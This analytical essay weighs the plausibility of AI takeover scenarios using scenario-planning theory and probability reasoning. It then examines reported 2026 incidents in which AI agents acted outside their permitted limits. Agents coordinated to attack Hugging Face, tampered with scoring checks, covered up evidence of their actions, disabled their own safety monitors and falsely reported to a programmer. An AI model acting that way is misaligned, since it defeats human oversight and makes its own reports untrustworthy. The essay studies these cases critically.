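In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could help people foresee harm. They used the Futures Wheel, in which participants write a development in the middle of a page, add its direct consequences around it, and then add the consequences of those. One of their examples is a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative. Families start talking to it every day, then quarrel and sue one another over its use, until the lawsuits overload the courts.

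The researchers ran 30 simulations for each of four uses of AI: companion chatbots, AI toys, griefbots and a "death app" for the end of life, which is still a concept. They also held Futures Wheel sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask an AI for suggestions. Other experts then rated the risks, with 170 rating the list from the simulations and 120 rating the list from the sessions.

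The agents produced more risks that could spread through society. The human experts found fewer and generally narrower risks, but the raters thought these more likely. Laypeople named more emotionally striking concerns. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers had filtered the agents' output for society-wide risks before anyone rated it. Seven senior specialists who reviewed most of the agents' list added 19 risks, so the list was far from complete. The ratings show which risks experts took seriously, but not which will happen. Fröhling and colleagues sensibly suggest using agents to widen the search and people to judge the results.

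### How a set can mislead

An analyst can get the story she wants by choosing the factors. If she favours a halt to AI development, she might draw one axis for how powerful AI becomes and another for whether people can control it. One corner of her diagram represents an AI takeover, and she can give that scenario ten pages and the other three a paragraph each. A lobbyist for AI companies might choose the amount of regulation and the speed of adoption, so that the worst scenario is one in which a country regulates too much and falls behind. Each set could be internally consistent. A reader can guard against this by asking which factor an opponent would have chosen and whether the set includes it.

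Readers also tend to treat the middle scenario as the forecast because it looks moderate. But its position depends on where the makers put the extremes, and they could shift the middle by adding a wilder scenario at one end. A set of four, like the OECD's, has no exact middle, although a title like "Progress Continues" may still sound like the official expectation. The number of scenarios doesn't show how probable each one is either. "Loss of Control" is one of ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations, but that doesn't mean it has a 10% chance of happening.

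Planners can also strike out a surprising combination too early. The earlier example ruled out a binding treaty between major powers at war. But Britain and Germany had both ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas, and neither used gas on the battlefield against the other in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may explain this better than the treaty does, but the combination was clearly possible. The planners should therefore drop that rule, which brings back 24 of the 27 futures it excluded. The other three stay out because they also combine accelerating progress with AI systems that only advise. Kosow describes a similar problem in climate research, where a later analysis found that a set of scenarios from the UN's climate panel had left out several fully consistent ones. Some researchers go further and argue that a slight inconsistency can signal that a system is about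 to change.

The AI sets differ on one such combination. The Centre for Future Generations dropped futures in which nobody has solved alignment and AI systems can't greatly speed up AI research, because it thought misalignment would matter less there. The Government Office for Science kept a similar future, "Open Frontier", in which progress slows and AI systems don't fully automate AI research, but some still gather resources and evade shutdown. The two groups define automated research differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a minister who saw only the first set could easily conclude that a slowdown would remove the danger of losing control.

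## When is a scenario plausible?

A team that rejects scenarios as implausible needs some idea of what the word means. According to *‘It’s All about What’s Possible’*, a study of futures researchers in the German armed forces, plausibility has become a central standard for government foresight over the past decade, but few researchers have looked at how officials apply it. Urueña López (2019) points out in *Understanding “plausibility”* that the term also has no agreed definition.

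By the definition given earlier, an event is plausible if there are positive reasons to think it could occur. That definition does not specify what counts as a reason or how strong the reasons have to be.

### Enough evidence that it could happen

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), by the sustainability researcher Arnim Wiek and colleagues, defines a scenario as sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". It turns this definition into a set of indications that scenario makers can look for, and illustrates them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. It also examines how plausibility differs from probability, consistency and desirability.

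One scenario might be that households in a desert city halve their water use by 2040. A planner might find another desert city that has already done it, a successful trial in one neighbourhood, or a well-understood cause such as a steep rise in the price of water. Each would support the scenario in a different way. The other city may have had far more lawns to remove. A trial with 200 volunteers shows that the equipment works, but not that less enthusiastic households would install it. The price rise gives people a reason to use less water, but perhaps not enough to halve their use. A mayor's desire for the scenario to happen is not, on its own, evidence that it could.

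Even a precedent can be hard to interpret. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann gives the example of a man who has spent 15 years in prison and in psychological treatment for a serious crime. His past makes another offence plausible only if the treatment has not changed him, and the people debating his release disagree about whether it has.

Historians face a similar problem when they fill gaps in the record. Currie and Sterelny (2017) argue that a story about the past needs more than logical consistency with the known facts. The more historians learn about how things worked at the time, the fewer stories they can accept. By the same reasoning, people who know little about how a future technology will work can accept many stories about it, and they can easily mistake being able to accept a story for having evidence in its favour.

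Currie and Sterelny also defend speculation, because a speculative story can make new evidence relevant. If a historian suspects that villagers abandoned their homes because the well dried up, she has a reason to examine the well. A weakly supported scenario can be useful in the same way, as long as somebody looks for the evidence it makes relevant.

The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the decision. One successful neighbourhood trial might justify a study of the city's pipes but would be a poor reason to cancel a planned reservoir.

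### Plausibility and probability

Scenario planners have often treated plausibility and probability as rival standards, and different schools have formed around the choice. The oil company Shell, which did much to popularize scenarios in business, avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s. Assigning probabilities that add up to 100% requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. Nobody can make such a list for a period of several decades, because some of the outcomes will be ones that nobody has thought of.

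The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a measure that avoids this problem, namely how surprised people would be if an event happened. A new restaurant might thrive or close within a year, and neither would surprise anyone who knows the trade. The two judgements don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the list of outcomes can remain incomplete. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, thinks Shackle's measure can explain why planners rely on plausibility and pay attention to extreme outcomes.

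However, on Shackle's scale, a sequence of events is only as surprising as its most surprising step. A story with twenty unsurprising steps is therefore unsurprising as a whole, although the chance that all twenty will happen may be tiny. Someone can correctly call such a story plausible while saying very little about whether to expect it.

Planners can combine the two standards by using plausibility to decide which scenarios deserve attention, then estimating probabilities where records support them. In the earlier cellar example, the state of the house and the drain makes a flood plausible, and planners can estimate its probability from the insurer's records. Other methods need probabilities from the start. In cross-impact analysis, for example, analysts estimate how one event would change the chances of others.

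Treating a feeling of implausibility as evidence of low probability is also risky. In a room of 23 people, it is slightly more likely than not that at least two share a birthday, assuming birthdays fall evenly across the year. Most people find this hard to believe until they see the calculation.

### Who is judging, and for what purpose

Urueña López calls his approach to plausibility relational and distinguishes two roles that plausibility plays in foresight. It can limit an exercise by excluding scenarios that don't deserve the time. It can also enable people to think about the future, because they have to explain what they would accept and why. He considers plausibility necessary for a good scenario but not sufficient.

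A team's purpose affects how it should handle disagreement about plausibility. Suppose a water company proposes to turn treated sewage into drinking water. Its engineers find the scenario plausible because the filters work, while residents find it implausible because they can't imagine their neighbours drinking it. If the team only wants to shorten its list of scenarios, it can take a vote. But if it wants to learn something, it should keep the disagreement, because the engineers have assumed that people will drink any safe water, and the residents have given a reason to doubt that.

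In a later thesis, *Anticipation and responsible innovation*, Urueña López (2022) adds that what people achieve by negotiating over plausibility depends on how open the surrounding system is to change. If the company has already signed a contract for the filters, every alternative may seem implausible simply because the company does not intend to allow it.

Some judgements are still better than others. A hydrologist and a new resident may disagree about a flood because the hydrologist has seen the river's records. But people should give reasons for their judgements, so that someone with different knowledge or interests can check them.

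In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) studied how users judge the plausibility of scenarios. She drew ideas about plausibility from the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tested the main hypotheses in a quantitative and qualitative experiment. She used the results to draw up a conceptual map of plausibility indicators, which also explains how people's assessments vary with the method used to build the scenario.

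The way scenarios are presented can affect how people compare them. One team might present a future as a story about a family, and another might present the same future as a table of factors. If readers rate one version as more plausible, the presentation has influenced them, because the evidence for both is the same.

### Plausible in a world that may never exist

Nordmann orders the kinds of possibility from least to most strict. The examples in the table are his, and each fails the standard in its row.

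| Standard | What it requires | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | It involves no contradiction | A circle with corners |
| Physically possible | It also breaks no law of nature | A perpetual-motion machine |
| Technically possible | It is also within human ability and conditions on earth | A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan |
| Feasible | It also serves its purpose and fits the money, laws, infrastructure and public attitudes of a given world | A tunnel under the Atlantic |
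| Plausible | People can also imagine it fairly easily in that world, and would not be terribly surprised if it came about | Horse-drawn buses as public transport today |

Nordmann considers probability, which may be high or low, only after this. He does not let the size of a disaster make up for weak plausibility. In his view, the fear that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the earth remains implausible however terrible the result. This gives him the kind of minimum standard that Roache's principle lacks.

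The series applies to a given world, real or invented. A novelist can invent a world where people read minds and then write a plausible plot in which the police arrest people before they commit a crime, even if readers don't believe that anyone will ever read minds.

A scenario about the future has to meet a further condition, because its makers present its world as one that could follow from ours. They have to show both that the arrests are plausible in a world of mind readers and that such a world could plausibly come about. Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared". One of his examples, which sounds less fanciful, is the claim that scientists will plausibly cure many genetic diseases once they can control the expression of RNA with atomic precision. A reader impressed by the cures may forget to ask whether scientists could plausibly achieve that control.

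A scenario can describe a plausible threat but an implausible response to it. Nordmann considers a climate catastrophe quite plausible, but finds it extremely implausible that people would respond by hanging huge mirrors between the earth and the sun.

His earlier objection about standpoint also applies here, because judging a future world by today's values imposes those values on people who may not share them.

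Nordmann concludes that experts should avoid such judgements where they can. He proposes two ways to restate a claim about a future with mind readers. One is to treat it as a purely imaginary world and ask whether people would want to live there. The other is to treat mind reading as an immediate extension of present research, with no leap of faith. He thinks many claims would not survive the second treatment, and perhaps none should.

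That is too strict for some ordinary planning. It is reasonable for a traffic engineer to consider an assumed world in which her town closes its only bridge. Even if the town has never done so, she can work out where queues would form, because the roads and drivers would be much the same.

The engineer can do this because most of what she knows still holds when a bridge is closed. If people could read minds, she could rely on almost nothing she knows about courts, friendships or police work. Nordmann's difficulty is therefore a matter of degree, and it gets worse with each assumption that removes knowledge needed to judge the next step. A reader can check for this by asking, at every step, which facts about the present world the writer still relies on and whether they would still be true after the earlier steps.

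Nordmann's own standard also has a weakness. He requires a plausible scenario to be fairly easy to imagine, but a skilled writer can make almost anything easier to imagine.

### Why a good story misleads

The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability of either one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and show how often people break it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

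In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would both happen that year. The second group gave higher estimates, even though two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone.

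The geometric mean of the forecasters' estimates, which reduces the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension of relations alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The forecasters thus gave the more detailed scenario more than three times the probability, although it can only come true if relations are suspended.

They made the same mistake about oil, though by a smaller margin. They put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption in 1983 at 0.22%, but the chance of such a fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the difference was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices, so the extra detail added less.

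Students made similar errors. Of 245 who assessed events for 1983, half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

These participants have a partial defence. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted himself. Those who read about an invasion of Poland learned of a possible cause that the others may have overlooked, and it can be reasonable to raise an estimate after such a reminder. On this view, the forecasters who read only about the break in relations erred by not thinking of what might cause it.

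But people also make the mistake when they see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. Only 29% of another group made the error when the question was about one man's heart attack and a different man's age. The link between age and heart attacks apparently made the combination more attractive.

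Some participants may have misunderstood the question. In ordinary conversation, if a statement that a man has had a heart attack appears next to one about a man over 55, it can seem to imply that the first man is younger than that. Tversky and Kahneman considered such misunderstandings, but concluded from participants' comments in later discussions that the errors were genuine.

Motives can have the same effect as causes. In another experiment, students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then ranked what the police might conclude. One possibility was that he had killed an employee, and some students saw a version which added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The version with the motive ranked higher on average, even though he could have killed the employee for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found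 that a motive is most persuasive when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the first thing people would think of.

A good scenario writer tries to make a story coherent. A lawyer can make her case more coherent by guessing at a motive, and a political analyst can do the same by adding a believable cause, but neither addition can make the whole account more probable. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies this point to futurists. When a futurist includes China in a story about an arms race, Yudkowsky asks how the futurist knows it will be China.

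Tversky and Kahneman thought that planners could use scenarios to stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that scenarios could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating its probability.

### Long chains and many routes

Consider a city's plan to open a tram line by 2035. The council has to approve the route, the government has to pay half, and the courts have to reject any lawsuits. The builders must then avoid bankruptcy and find no Roman ruins, the trams must arrive, and the inspectors must pass the line. If each of these seven steps has an 80% chance and they are all independent, the chance that the line will open on time is:

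0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

The plan has about a 79% chance of failing at some step, even though no single failure is likely. Yet a brochure that describes each step in detail, with a picture of the mayor cutting the ribbon, might make the opening seem almost certain. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome that requires a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. The bias affects hopeful stories as well as frightening ones.

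Someone who defends a frightening claim can use the same arithmetic in reply. Suppose a hospital manager says that the outside electricity supply might fail this year. She describes a storm bringing down the power line, and a colleague answers that this has only a 5% chance. He may be right, but the supply could also fail because of a flooded substation, a fire in a transformer, a digger cutting the cable or a software fault. If each of the five has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is:

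1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Her storm story was doubtful, but her general claim also covered other routes. To refute that claim, the colleague would have to deal with those routes too, including any that neither of them has thought of.

Both results assume independence, which is rare outside textbooks. The table shows how far they can move if the individual chances stay the same.

| | Independent | As much overlap as possible | As little overlap as possible |
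|---|---|---|---|
| All seven steps happen, at 80% each | 21% | 80% | 0% |
| At least one of five routes happens, at 5% each | 23% | 5% | 25% |

A chain of steps is more likely to succeed when the steps depend on some of the same conditions. A council that approves a tram route has probably checked that the government will pay, so success at the first step makes later successes more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other six has a 95% chance once the earlier steps have succeeded, the line has about a 59% chance of opening on time. The steps could also be related in such a way that at least one always fails, in which case the line would never open on time.

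If the 80% is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, as with the percentages in Carlsmith's report, it already accounts for dependence between the steps. The product, 21%, then needs no correction.

Overlap between routes has the opposite effect. If one great storm is the only thing that could flood the substation, start the fire and cause the other failures, the hospital faces a single 5% risk listed five times. The manager could also lengthen her list without adding any danger by splitting the storm into wind, ice and lightning and giving each the full 5%.

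The routes may also share a condition that the list leaves out. Suppose the hospital has a backup generator that fails one time in ten, whatever has happened to the outside supply. The wards will go dark only if both the supply and the generator fail, which has a chance of about 2.3%. Adding more routes would raise this figure slowly, but a better generator would reduce the risk from all of them. However, if the substation flood also fills the generator room, that route is much more dangerous than the calculation suggests. Arguments that an AI takeover could happen in many ways need the same check for conditions that every route shares.

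### Criteria for any scenario

The following criteria apply to scenarios about trams, water or AI, and work best as a guide to what needs investigating. A contradiction is enough to reject a scenario as written, but missing evidence may only mean that nobody has looked yet. Readers who apply the criteria too strictly would also exclude real surprises, especially since people routinely see the future as a continuation of the past, as Derbyshire (2025) observes in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*.

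1. The writers start from the present world and state each assumption that departs from it.
2. The steps don't contradict one another or the laws of nature. They also fit existing limits of money, law and equipment, unless the writers explain how those limits would change.
3. Each important step has evidence in its favour, such as a precedent, a working prototype or a cause that people understand.
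4. The evidence for later steps would still hold in the world that the earlier steps create.
5. The people and organisations involved have reasons to act as they do, given what they would know at the time.
6. The main steps remain credible without the names, dates and motives that make the story vivid.
7. People with different knowledge and interests can see the reasoning and have had a chance to challenge it.
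8. The conclusion is no stronger than the evidence. One credible path can show that something could happen, but a claim that it probably will also requires estimates for the steps, the other routes and the connections between them.

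## Do AI takeover scenarios meet plausibility criteria?

Bareis and colleagues assessed how well academic papers support the AI catastrophes they describe, and judged them unfavourably. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles that linked AI with catastrophe or human extinction, or that discussed uncontrollable or "rogue" AI. They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and checked the remaining 188 for relevance, keeping 110. They then read these in full and dropped 29 that didn't meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the final 81 papers.

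### What the 81 papers leave out

Many of the papers measure AI against people, often by its scores in games and tests. Bareis and colleagues object that a high score at one task is weak evidence of general ability. Many papers also link the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or free will, and they tend to assume that machines will acquire these traits but don't explain how. At this point in the argument, the papers often switch from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work. The reviewers found the term so poorly defined that they call AGI more a mindset than a theory.

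Calculated probabilities are also common. One paper estimates a 5% chance that AGI will arrive within a few years and assumes that it will threaten humanity as soon as it exists. Another speculates that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make their authors look like experts who can calculate the future. The criticism fits the second figure, which looks like an accident statistic although there is no record of past AGIs to calculate it from. It is less fair to Carlsmith, whose report is not in the sample, because he used his numbers to show where he was unsure.

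The most useful finding is that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, money, laws or political decisions on which AI development depends. One exception argues that AI progress will run into physical limits because engineers are finding it ever harder to shrink transistors. Another compares runaway AI to a market economy that already pursues profit beyond anyone's control.

Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a list of questions for judging work on AI catastrophe. The table paraphrases most of these questions and shows how relevant each group is to plausibility.

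| Subject | Questions | Bearing on plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Do the authors infer progress from games and benchmarks? Do they equate human and machine understanding? | Some, if a later step needs general ability |
| Loss of control | What would show that AGI exists and people have lost control? Do the authors treat superhuman ability as the inevitable result of more computing? | Strong, because the answers show what evidence there is |
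| Development over time | Do the authors expect steady growth, exponential growth or neither? Do they present the risk as calculable? What tone and imagery do they use? | Strong for growth and calculation, none for tone |
| Surrounding conditions | Do the authors discuss economic, material and political factors, such as ownership and regulation? | Strong |
| The speaker | Do the authors or their organisations gain from attention to AI? | None, unless readers have to take a claim on trust |

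They judge the scenarios to be speculative "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They don't consider these futures plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize.

### How far the verdict reaches

The papers' failure to support their scenarios does not make the scenarios implausible. Bareis and colleagues can say that this literature hasn't shown that an AI takeover is plausible. To call the takeover itself a wishful worry, they would have to examine the best case for it, wherever it was published.

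Their sample leaves out much of that case. They chose indexed journals because they expected high standards, but they cite an earlier review that found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their method therefore excluded Carlsmith's report and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that critics of AI risk also seem to publish elsewhere, so the sample may be a poor guide to both sides.

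They also seldom say how many papers share a fault. They write that "many" papers do one thing and "almost no" paper does another, but "almost no" could mean three papers or none. They have published the full list of papers, so someone else could count them.

The finding about consciousness is a problem for papers that depend on machine consciousness, but it doesn't undermine the takeover scenario given at the start. A takeover requires a system that pursues a goal effectively, which a system can do without being conscious. A chess program, for example, beats people without being aware of anything.

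Finally, the search predates several detailed scenarios published in 2025. The complaint about missing conditions is worth checking against them.

### Fast, slow and fatal

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the scenario in *The AI 2027 Report* a "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like, and say they based it on trends, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and their own earlier forecasts. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its AI research, and Chinese spies steal one of its models. When staff find signs that the newest system is working against them, a committee must decide whether to carry on. In one ending the company carries on and the AI eventually kills everyone, while in the other it slows down and builds systems it can monitor.

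*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) follows an AI system called U3. A company trains it through repeated rounds of self-improvement, and it soon automates most of the company's research. Staff worry that they can't understand its internal reasoning, but competition with other companies and countries leads them to ignore the problem. U3 develops its own goals and secretly gains control of the company's computers while still appearing cooperative.

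Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a much slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, in which no AI has to plot or seize anything. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI does more of this, those institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies can ignore a strike without losing much income. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since some have found it easy to ignore their citizens. However, oil companies still employ people, and AI could do government work, such as writing laws, that oil cannot.

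Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, at the research institute RAND, started instead with the outcome in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year. They asked whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't show that it definitely could, but they couldn't rule it out. Extinction is a demanding standard, because a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. They thought an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people's help while avoiding detection, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

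All four works state conditions of the kind that Bareis and colleagues missed.

| Work | Material conditions | Political conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Enough computing power, AI that speeds up research, and later robot factories | Rivalry between the United States and China, and a committee that chooses to continue |
| Clymer | AI that can operate computers and automate research | Commercial and international competition that leads people to ignore warnings |
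| Kulveit and colleagues | AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people | Companies and governments that fall behind if they keep people in charge |
| RAND | Control of weapons, laboratories or chemical plants, and machines that can maintain themselves | People who fail to notice or respond in time |

A writer can state a condition without supporting it. Real trends support the computing power projected in *AI 2027*, but the factories near the end depend mainly on the assumption that a superintelligence could build them unusually fast. A factory needs steel, electricity and permission to connect to the grid, and present trends in AI research are little help in estimating how quickly a superintelligence could get them.

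The works also support different conclusions. RAND's doubts about extinction are weak evidence against a takeover that leaves people alive, and evidence that AI agents deceive their supervisors adds little to Kulveit's argument, which doesn't depend on deception. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks for a similar reason. He criticizes discussions of catastrophe for rarely tracing the steps from today's systems to the harm, and he recommends mapping them.

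### One scenario in seven links

Clymer's story is easy to map this way because it's short and depends on a single AI system. The table breaks this kind of takeover into seven links and gives the strongest support for each.

| Link | What the story requires | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capable autonomous systems | AI that can outperform a whole company of experts | Precedents for long unsupervised projects, extrapolation for the rest |
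| Goals that diverge from instructions | A lasting aim that nobody chose | Precedents for narrow, short-lived aims, theory for lasting ones |
| Concealment | Hiding that aim from people for months | Tests and incidents on a small scale |
| Action outside permitted limits | Using systems and data without authorization | Several incidents |
| Coordination | Many copies working on one plan | One large incident and reports of smaller ones |
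| Lasting control of resources | Computers, money and factories that people can't take back | Theory, and brief unauthorized access |
| Failure of the human response | Nobody stops it in time, or ever | Precedents for delay, none for permanent failure |

Much of the evidence comes from one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for its users.

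Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including the reasoning that the models wrote out before acting. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The report is unusually detailed, but OpenAI asked for the investigation and chose the period it would cover (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The investigators also had only six days at the company, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. The report's figures are therefore estimates.

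### Capable systems with the wrong aims

The agents worked for days without supervision and got into another company's production systems, which is a precedent for the first link, at least in cybersecurity. They were less successful at getting a passing mark, which was their goal. The test's makers had mistakenly given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents found a way to produce the correct answers early on, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to check how they had got them, and they spent most of the following days trying to fool that check. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

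Clymer's U3 has to be far more capable than present systems, since it outwits its makers and then runs an economy. The evidence that AI could become this capable comes from extending trends in AI progress. Test results may also overstate what present systems can do. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

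OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some observers found this less alarming. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, the agents had no goal of their own and pursued their assignment much too hard.

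The investigators' later evidence supports only part of that. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and classed 97 of them as interested in the scoring system. Nobody found an agent with the goal of ruling the world. But the agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". So the agents did have some information about what they were doing, even if words like "know" suggest more than anyone can establish about a language model.

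Some agents also acted against their own assignments by joining experiments in which they would probably lose their own passing mark but would give the others useful information. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training might explain this, because the company had sometimes trained agents to collaborate.

None of this amounts to the goal Clymer gives U3, which lasts for months and concerns the world outside the test. The case that an AI would have that kind of goal is still theoretical. It relies on Bostrom's claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, and on the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the goal its designers want. The July incident is good evidence for the second claim, but we can't tell from it what a stronger system would want. The investigators also had no mandate to find out how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would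 have done something worse. METR wants future investigations to cover both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

An experiment that autumn shows how much the instructions can matter. The research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a report by the news site BleepingComputer. About 40 agents then probed the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark that the task mentioned. Epoch later recorded 36,411 requests in three hours to a test address it had set up. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the agents persisted because they were told to, but this explains the break-in attempts less well, since nobody had asked for them.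 Epoch couldn't confirm which model the agents used, so this is weaker evidence than the July records.

### Hiding things and breaking rules

At least 20% of the agents in the July records showed a clear interest in altering the evidence of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In every case that Wijk and colleagues examined, the written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scoring system, never people. Cheating to pass a test doesn't show that an agent has a hidden aim beyond passing it, as U3 does when it pretends to cooperate.

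Other cases involve people more directly. METR classed about 25 of 44 incidents from early 2026 as deceptive, and in five of them the agent's actions could have fooled even users who looked more closely. It also cites an Anthropic system card, a company's report on its safety tests of a model. The card describes an agent that made its results look less precise so that a solution it got by cheating would seem plausible to a human reviewer.

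In October 2026, OpenAI found two more agents that had weakened their own monitoring. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that one had orders not to send messages in the company's chat app and treated this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while copying code and then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI-Agent schaltet eigene Überwachung ab* sensibly cautions that a false statement doesn't by itself prove intent to deceive. Language models also make false statements by mistake, and an agent can misread its orders.

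People only learn about AI's attempts to hide things when those attempts fail, so the known cases may make AI look worse at hiding them than it is. But believers in takeover can't treat undiscovered successes as evidence, since anyone could use that argument to support any secret plot. In the known cases, agents hid small things for short periods, usually to finish a task.

Of the seven links, action outside permitted limits has the best support. Before the July attack, 533 agents had already been exchanging messages for some hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Tests outside OpenAI have found similar conduct. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests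 advanced AI, published a report on the incident in August.

There were exceptions in July. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack as malicious, and it did not take part. Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting any of Hugging Face's machines. In a separate case, which OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Such restraint is also evidence, but it would need to be more common before anyone could rely on it.

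Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to describing any of this as AI going rogue, which it calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Three weeks later, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing entitled "Rogue AI". METR's president testified there that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had actually observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Techdirt is right about the word, since "rogue" suggests a rebel with a grievance. But this link requires only that an AI take the action, and people need protection from harmful actions whether or not the AI has a motive.

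A more serious objection is that the July tests took place under unusual conditions. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and most of the agents ran on a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. That may well be true, but OpenAI is judging its own systems. The October cases make the claim a little less reassuring, because they occurred during ordinary coding work and the agents interfered with the monitoring.

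### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

Separate copies of an AI have now found one another and cooperated. Before July, a sceptic could have said that they would have no means or reason to do so. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They assigned one another work, set up rules for vetoing risky steps, and used digital signatures to prove who had written what. When the agent that started the message board came across another with the same task and a larger budget, it passed on its notes so that the work could continue.

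The agents often coordinated badly. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a proposal and then went ahead. Some overwrote each other's work or confidently announced false patterns in random events. The investigators also warn that their AI assistants may have exaggerated how impressive and well organized the attack was. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model, which probably made it easier for them to understand one another. That limits what the incident shows about cooperation between different companies' systems, but it is still relevant to Clymer's story, where U3 is also one model running as many copies.

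The behaviour wasn't an isolated event either. OpenAI says it began in its research systems in May and concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

### Keeping what they took

Nobody has observed an AI system take lasting control of anything important. A large share of the July agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents continued to compromise parts of OpenAI's own systems after that. In the Hindustan Times article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell cites this as a significant loss of control that has already happened. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the same article covers, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. A few days in July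 arguably meet that definition, but a takeover would require lasting control.

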